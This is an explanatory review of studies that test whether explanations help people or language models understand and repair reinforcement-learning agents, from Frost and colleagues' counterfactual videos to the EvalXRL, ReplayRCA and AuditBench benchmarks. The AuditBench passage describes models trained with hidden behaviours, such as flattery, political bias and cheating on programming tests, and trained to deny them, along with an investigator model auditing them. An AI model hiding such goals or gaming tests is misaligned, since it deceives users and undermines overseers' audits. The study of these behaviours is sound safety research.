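An agent that does well in familiar surroundings may fail in new ones. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether videos could prepare people for such failures. Their agent had learned to reach a goal in a simple world of four connected rooms, always starting from the same room. Participants then had to judge its behaviour when it started in a room where it usually failed.

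Frost and colleagues use the term "counterfactual state" for a situation that the agent could reach but normally would not. A separate program steers the agent there and hands back control, and the video shows what the agent does next. The method neither makes minimal changes to a query state nor looks for states that lead to a specified different action, but it does guarantee that every situation shown can occur.

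One group watched ten random videos of ordinary play. Another watched ten videos chosen because they contained the moments when the agent was most certain of its action, the idea that Huang's group used for critical states. A third watched ten videos that began in counterfactual states. In one task, each participant picked the agent's own behaviour from three possible continuations and did this ten times. In another, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal.

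| Videos watched | Recognised the agent's behaviour | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Most certain moments | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Counterfactual | 36.4% | 69.0% |
| Expected from guessing | 33.3% | 50% |

In the recognition task, people who saw the counterfactual videos did significantly better than those who saw the other two kinds. But with only ten people per group, their score of 36.4% is indistinguishable from guessing. The difference arose because the other groups did much worse than chance.

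The choice of wrong answers probably explains this. One wrong answer showed an agent that always reached the goal, which was a reasonable choice for people who had only seen the agent start from its usual room, where it does well. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that succeeds in one situation will succeed everywhere. The counterfactual videos seem to have corrected this assumption without enabling people to recognise the agent, even though they had watched it in the same part of the world. The group with random videos is close to a no-explanation condition, and its 4% suggests that watching ordinary play can leave people with a confident but false expectation.

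In the prediction task, the groups did not differ significantly, and even an accuracy of 69% may not reflect skill. Frost and colleagues used two agents for this task, each of which could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

The experiment was also an easy case for the method because the world was small enough for the researchers to hand-write a steering program that reached every part of it. In a larger world, the program would have to learn where to go and might miss the places where the agent fails.

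### Finding what triggers a fault

Amitai and colleagues asked 13 graduate students, who had all taken at least one course in AI or machine learning, to find the event that made a simulated car start trying to hit others. Eight searched for clips with the ASQ-IT tool, and five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-Div. These five could move back and forth through 40 clips but could not ask for a particular situation.

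Participants first used their system to find the trigger of a different fault from a list of four. They then watched two clips of the colliding car, wrote down one or more possible triggers, and returned to the system to test them and choose one answer. Each session took about 45 minutes, and participants thought aloud in front of one of the researchers.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a longer account of the same study, gives every participant's scores. The maximum was 3.

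| Group | Average before testing their ideas | Average final score | Named the exact trigger at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-Div | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

ASQ-IT did better on the final scores, but the groups are tiny. Fisher's exact test comparing four of eight with one of five gives a p-value of about 0.56. The change in scores looks more impressive, since scores rose by 0.88 in one group and fell by 0.6 in the other.

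However, the scoring rule makes the change hard to interpret. Participants scored 2 if they had the exact trigger among several guesses. This was possible only before they tested their ideas, because their final answer had to be a single trigger. Anyone who started with a 2 therefore had to move up to 3 or down to 1 or 0. The rule affected the HIGHLIGHTS-Div group more, because its participants had written down 1.8 triggers on average, compared with 1.25 for ASQ-IT participants. The HIGHLIGHTS-Div group had also started with better ideas, and with so few people it is unclear whether this was chance or an effect of the earlier task.

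The recordings show more clearly than the scores why ASQ-IT might help. Users could describe a situation they suspected, watch several clips of it and then watch similar situations with one element missing. One participant suspected that the trigger was a certain lane combined with a certain position relative to another car. They asked for clips with both, then with only the position, and then with only the lane. Five ASQ-IT users thought of the exact trigger at some point, and four of them confirmed it and gave it as their answer.

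People with HIGHLIGHTS-Div had to wait for a useful clip to come up. Three of the five rejected the exact trigger and chose a more general one that was only partly right. In the earlier task, one of them explained that the "decision was based on what I saw most".

Participants in the Space Invaders study of counterfactual states could not follow up a suspicion by asking for a picture in which, say, only the barriers differed. The ASQ-IT study suggests that being able to do so might help people diagnose a fault, but this would need to be tested with pictures, more participants and people who have no training in AI. In a separate study, 40 people without such training did well at matching descriptions and clips to ASQ-IT's search terms, but they did not have to find a fault.

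### Explaining why an agent failed

Explanations helped most in a study of a household agent that makes coffee in a simplified two-dimensional world. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained agents in a fixed environment and then changed something in it, so that each agent failed or took an inefficient route. Participants had to work out what had changed. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, so that people could not rely on what they knew about coffee.

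The 33 people in the control group watched a video of the agent and saw four snapshots from it. The other 37 also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent would have expected to see in order to take the right action. All participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so the chance of guessing both correctly was 1 in 16, or about 6%.

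| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanations | Correct without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked access to an object the recipe needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The study's strengths are that Singh and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, included a no-explanation condition and asked a question that was hard to guess. They calculated the p-value for all four scenarios together as if each person's four answers were independent, which exaggerates the certainty. But they also tested each scenario separately, with one answer per person, and all four of those p-values are below 0.006.

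It is less clear what the pictures added. The agents never saw objects move or disappear during training, and the researchers intentionally made them *overfit*, or adapt so closely to one layout that they could not cope with another. Such an agent therefore expects to see much the same layout as the original. Participants could solve the task by looking for the difference between the snapshot and the generated picture, so a plain screenshot of the kitchen before the change might have worked just as well. Adding a third group with such screenshots would show whether people benefited from an explanation of the agent or merely from knowing what the kitchen used to look like.

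An agent trained in many different kitchens would be a harder test. There would be no single original layout to show, and the generated picture would have to isolate the part of the scene that mattered for the decision. In one scenario, the agent failed after losing an object the recipe did not need. This comes closest to the hidden dependence on the opponent's paddle in Pong, because nobody would expect the object to matter. It was also the hardest scenario, and only ten of the 37 people answered correctly even with explanations.

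### What participants say and what they achieve

All 60 participants in Olson and colleagues' study called the explanations useful and only one called the video useful, even though the nearest-neighbour group had done better with the videos alone. People who do not know the right answer cannot tell whether a picture helped them find it, and may call it useful because it gave them something to reason with.

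In the Pac-Man study, the mismatch between opinions and performance ran the other way. Huber and colleagues asked participants to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The control group, which understood the agents least, averaged 3.77, and the CSE group averaged 3.20 (p = 0.004). The researchers had predicted that the GANterfactual-RL group would be more satisfied than the control group, but the one-tailed p-value was 0.996. A test in the other direction would have given about 0.004, so the GANterfactual-RL group, which understood the agents best, was probably less satisfied than the control group.

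Some people in both explanation groups complained about artefacts in the images, and Huber and colleagues think that interpreting the images took extra mental effort. The control group rated ordinary game screens, which have no artefacts and need no interpretation. It may have given higher ratings only because its material was easier to look at.

Towers and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in every answer. In the table, "confident" combines the two highest confidence ratings, and the last column gives participants' average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well they understood the explanation.

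| Explanation | All answers correct | Share of answers given confidently | Confident answers correct | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar play | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Importance map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they were right far less often with the description. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is clear, and participants may have rated its clarity instead of how much they learned from it about the goal. The reward forecast ranked second for accuracy and last for self-rated understanding.

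With the importance maps, people were confident in nearly half of their answers, and those answers were no better than guesses. A customer who felt sure without good reason would be worse off than one who had no idea, because they may stop looking. With the videos, confidence was somewhat informative, as accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, excluding the five answers rated "very unconfident".

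In the ASQ-IT and coffee studies, the groups with better final scores were also more satisfied. All five people with HIGHLIGHTS-Div complained that they had no control over what they saw. In the coffee study, people who received explanations also reported less mental effort and more trust. The extra trust is not clearly good, because participants had just watched the agent fail or waste time in all four scenarios. Knowing why it failed might help people prevent the next failure, as Singh and colleagues hope, but the study did not test this.

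Ratings sometimes rise as performance improves and sometimes fall, so they cannot replace a task with right and wrong answers. They are more informative when experimenters collect them alongside such a task, but even then a five-point scale does not specify how often someone who is "confident" should be right.

Experimenters could solve this by asking participants for the probability that they have picked the flawed agent. When participants say 80%, about 80% of those answers should be correct. Each answer can be scored with the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% and is wrong scores 0.81, while someone who says 50% because they are guessing scores 0.25 whether they are right or wrong. An explanation that makes people surer without making them more accurate would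 produce a worse score, even if every participant called it useful.

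## Using a language model in place of human participants

The six-group experiment that would separate the effects of the images, highlights and chart needs 372 people. Testing several kinds of flaw, with several agents for each, would need many more. Some researchers therefore propose replacing the participants with a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Recent models can also take images as input and write and run code.

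Rachum and colleagues expect a language model to be orders of magnitude cheaper and faster than human participants, and using one avoids the approvals that research on people requires. A model can also start afresh for every run, whereas a person who has learned which agent is flawed cannot take the same test again. They also argue that engineers increasingly leave debugging to coding models, so an explanation that helps such a model would be useful even if nobody read it. This last argument holds for developers but not for acceptance tests, where the customer is a person.

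### How EvalXRL would work

Rachum and colleagues call their planned benchmark EvalXRL. It tests whether an explanation method helps a coding model repair a faulty agent. They present a design and three hypotheses, with no results, and leave the first trial run to a follow-up paper. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers plant a fault in the training code or the environment, for example by making the agent too short-sighted.
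2. The coding model receives the source code, the agent's parameters and one explanation method, packaged with its papers, documentation and tools.
3. The model uses the method as often as its budget allows and changes the settings to test new ideas about the cause. It can also run experiments and retrain the agent.
4. The model submits its repaired agent, and a sealed copy of the environment measures how well the agent performs.

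The score is

repair score = (P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

where *P* is the performance of the repaired, the broken and the sound agent. If the broken agent averages 20 points, the sound one 100 and the repaired one 80, the score is 0.75. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 as 1, but the researchers will also report the unlimited values, which show whether an attempted repair did harm.

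The researchers use two control conditions to interpret the score. In one, the coding model has no explanation method, and the researchers subtract its score from the score with the method. If the model reaches 0.60 without the method and 0.75 with it, the method adds 0.15. In the other, called the "cheat oracle", the researchers tell the model in words what the fault is. If the model still doesn't fully repair the fault, the remaining difficulty is in carrying out the repair.

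Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of method and fault, and will set the final number after a pilot. Six could be too few. If the standard deviation of scores between runs were 0.3 (an invented figure), comparing six runs with a method to six without would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5. Detecting a difference of 0.1 with the same probability would take about 140 runs of each kind, which is far more practical with a model than with people.

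The first hypothesis is that different methods help with different faults, so no single ranking of methods holds for all faults. The second is that a model that is told the fault will do well but not always perfectly. The third is that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault than using no method, because it indicates with high confidence a real symptom unrelated to the cause. The nearest-neighbour images may have misled people in a similar way.

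### Repairing an agent and judging one

Repairing an agent usually requires a diagnosis, and many people who found the flawed Space Invaders agent could not give one. But a coding model can repair an agent without understanding it. It might find an odd number in the training code, or retrain a cooling controller on winter weather without working out why the old one failed. Subtracting the score the model gets without an explanation method excludes repairs it would have made anyway, but does not show that the explanation led to understanding. Rachum and colleagues accept that a method could raise the score by bypassing understanding. They do not score whether the model names the fault, because they expect such judgements to be subjective.

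A customer has to accept or reject an agent but need not repair it. EvalXRL prompts the model to repair every agent, so it cannot measure how often an explanation makes a sound agent look faulty. EvalXRL's score would also fail for a flaw like the hidden ship, because the two Space Invaders agents had almost equal average game scores and the formula would divide by a number close to zero. Experimenters would first have to find a version of the game in which the flaw lowers the agent's score.

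Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test diagnosis more directly by allowing only one corrected action. Their agents are language models that do office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds. When an agent fails, another model reads the record, picks one step and proposes a different action for it. Five times, the researchers restore the shop to its state just before that step, carry out the new action and let the agent continue. They repeat this with the agent's original action as a placebo and subtract the placebo's success rate from the new action's.

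In the placebo condition, which replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded although nobody had corrected anything. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but none of the differences between models was significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons.

Even when a correction makes the agent succeed, the corrected step may not be where the agent first went wrong. For example, if an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can lead to success.

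Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs step by step, without knowing whether a run would fail. The models intervened in nearly all of the 62 failing runs and in one to eight of the 25 successful ones, so this design does measure false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it diagnosed known failures but only 30.6 when it supervised the same runs. The other three models that did both tasks showed no significant difference. The study used no explanation methods or human participants, so it is useful here mainly for its way of scoring a diagnosis.

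### Explanations that do not help a model

Two benchmarks have tested whether tools and explanations help one language model understand another. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 predict how likely two smaller models were to answer "yes" to questions on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. For each prediction, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the smaller model's answers, either alone or with explanations. It never saw an explanation of the answer it had to predict.

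The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

| Explanation | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactual | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own written reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Most important words (attention) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Most important words (Integrated Gradients) | 0.10 | 0.09 |

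No method reliably did better than giving no explanation. Each counterfactual was the most similar recorded question to which the model had given a clearly different answer, so the counterfactuals resembled nearest-neighbour images.

GPT-4 could use good explanations. Mills and colleagues built a simple artificial model and wrote accurate explanations of it. A vague explanation reduced GPT-4's prediction error from 0.54 to 0.30, and one that gave the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. The poor results were therefore probably due to the explanations, at least for a predictor as capable as GPT-4.

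In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an investigating model a task closer to finding a flawed agent. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. Each tool was tested 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

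| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" | 22.3% |

Text completion makes a model continue plain text outside its usual chat format. It helped only when another model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it didn't use text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs, and its success rate was no better than with chat alone.

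Sheshadri and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* for cases like this, where a tool reveals the right evidence without making the investigator more successful. The investigator left tools unused and also followed false leads. Honesty steering alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. When one tool's output pointed to programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

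Both benchmarks support testing an explanation by what someone achieves with it, but they do not show that people would fail in the same cases as a language model or for the same reasons.

### Whether models agree with people

There is some evidence that language models can reproduce the results of human studies. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven models and reproduced most of the original conclusions, although agreement varied between models.

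Kenny and colleagues adapted five human studies for 14 models and compared how people and models ranked the explanations. The rank correlation averaged 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This is encouraging, but three of the studies compared only three conditions. With three conditions, a random order has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time, because three of the six possible orders do.

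The study closest to EvalXRL had 70 healthcare professionals improve a classifier using one of three displays of explanations. Six of the 14 language models reproduced the human order exactly, six reproduced it partly, and two came closer to the reverse. The whole confidence interval was above zero for only five models. Kenny and colleagues also left one set of tasks out of their main results because the models did so well without explanations that there was little left to improve.

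They explain why a model can get the order right even when its scores are wrong. If μ is people's average score with an explanation and ε is the model's error, the model is certain to preserve the order of explanations *i* and *j* if

|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|

In the Space Invaders study, 90% of people succeeded with CSE and 47% with nearest-neighbour images. A language model that scored 60% and 52% would rank the methods correctly but badly underestimate how well people do with CSE, so it would be of little use to a customer who wants to know how often people miss a flaw. When human averages are close together, even small errors in the model's scores can reverse the ranking.

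Agreement on ratings is weaker evidence than agreement on performance. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations for qualities such as clarity and faithfulness, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with those of 48 people. They also compared its faithfulness ratings with a test that removes the features an explanation marks as important and measures how much the prediction changes. The correlation was −0.13, so explanations that did better on this test did not tend to get higher faithfulness ratings.

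Mills and colleagues compared GPT-4 with ten people who each worked for 40 hours. Overall, no explanation method clearly helped GPT-4 or the people. On hiring decisions, however, some explanations helped the people, while GPT-4 did equally well without them. Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that fails with a coding model is unlikely to help a person. The hiring result is a problem for this argument because a capable model may not need explanations that would help a person.

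Running one model many times also cannot replace studying a varied group of people. Kenny and colleagues point out that one model's answers need not vary in the way people's answers do. A thousand runs may measure that model's behaviour precisely but still tell us little about customers, who differ in experience and attention.

### What would justify the substitution

Rachum and colleagues propose interviewing about 12 people with software engineering skills and comparing their verdicts on each explanation with the model's. They would use a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Until they have done this, they regard EvalXRL as "a filter, not a substitute". Twelve interviews could reveal serious mismatches, but they would not show that the model can stand in for customers without technical training.

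To justify the substitution, a study would need to give people and the model the same agents, explanations and questions. It would include agents without flaws, agents with several kinds of flaw, and explanations known to mislead people. The flaws should be new, because the model's training data may include descriptions of the hidden ship.

The researchers should also decide in advance what counts as agreement between the model and people. They could take pairs of explanation methods where people clearly do better with one, and check whether the model also does better with it. To show with 95% confidence that the model matches people on more than 80% of such pairs, they would need 14 independent pairs with no mismatches, or 22 with one mismatch. Repeating the human study with new participants would show how closely two human studies agree, which is the fairest standard for the model.

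Passing this check would justify using the model to rank similar explanations for similar flaws. Researchers could use it to estimate people's success and false-alarm rates only if its rates also matched theirs within a margin set beforehand. They would need to repeat the check for each new version of the model.

### Why visual fidelity needs people

Visual fidelity depends on how an image looks to people, so a model can only predict what they would say. It might identify every generated image from a faint pixel pattern that nobody can see, or accept a blurred barrier that any player would notice, and its score would then not describe what people see. The comparisons by Kenny and colleagues and by Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues do not help here, because neither tested whether images looked real.

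Researchers could still use a model to screen images if they first compared its judgments with people's ratings of the same images, using images from the game and kind of generator they are studying. Matching averages would not be enough, since the model might still disagree with people about which images look real.

Researchers can check validity without human judges. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends automatic checks before any experiment with people, to confirm that explanations reflect the model they explain. It warns that studies with unfaithful explanations may measure only a placebo effect.
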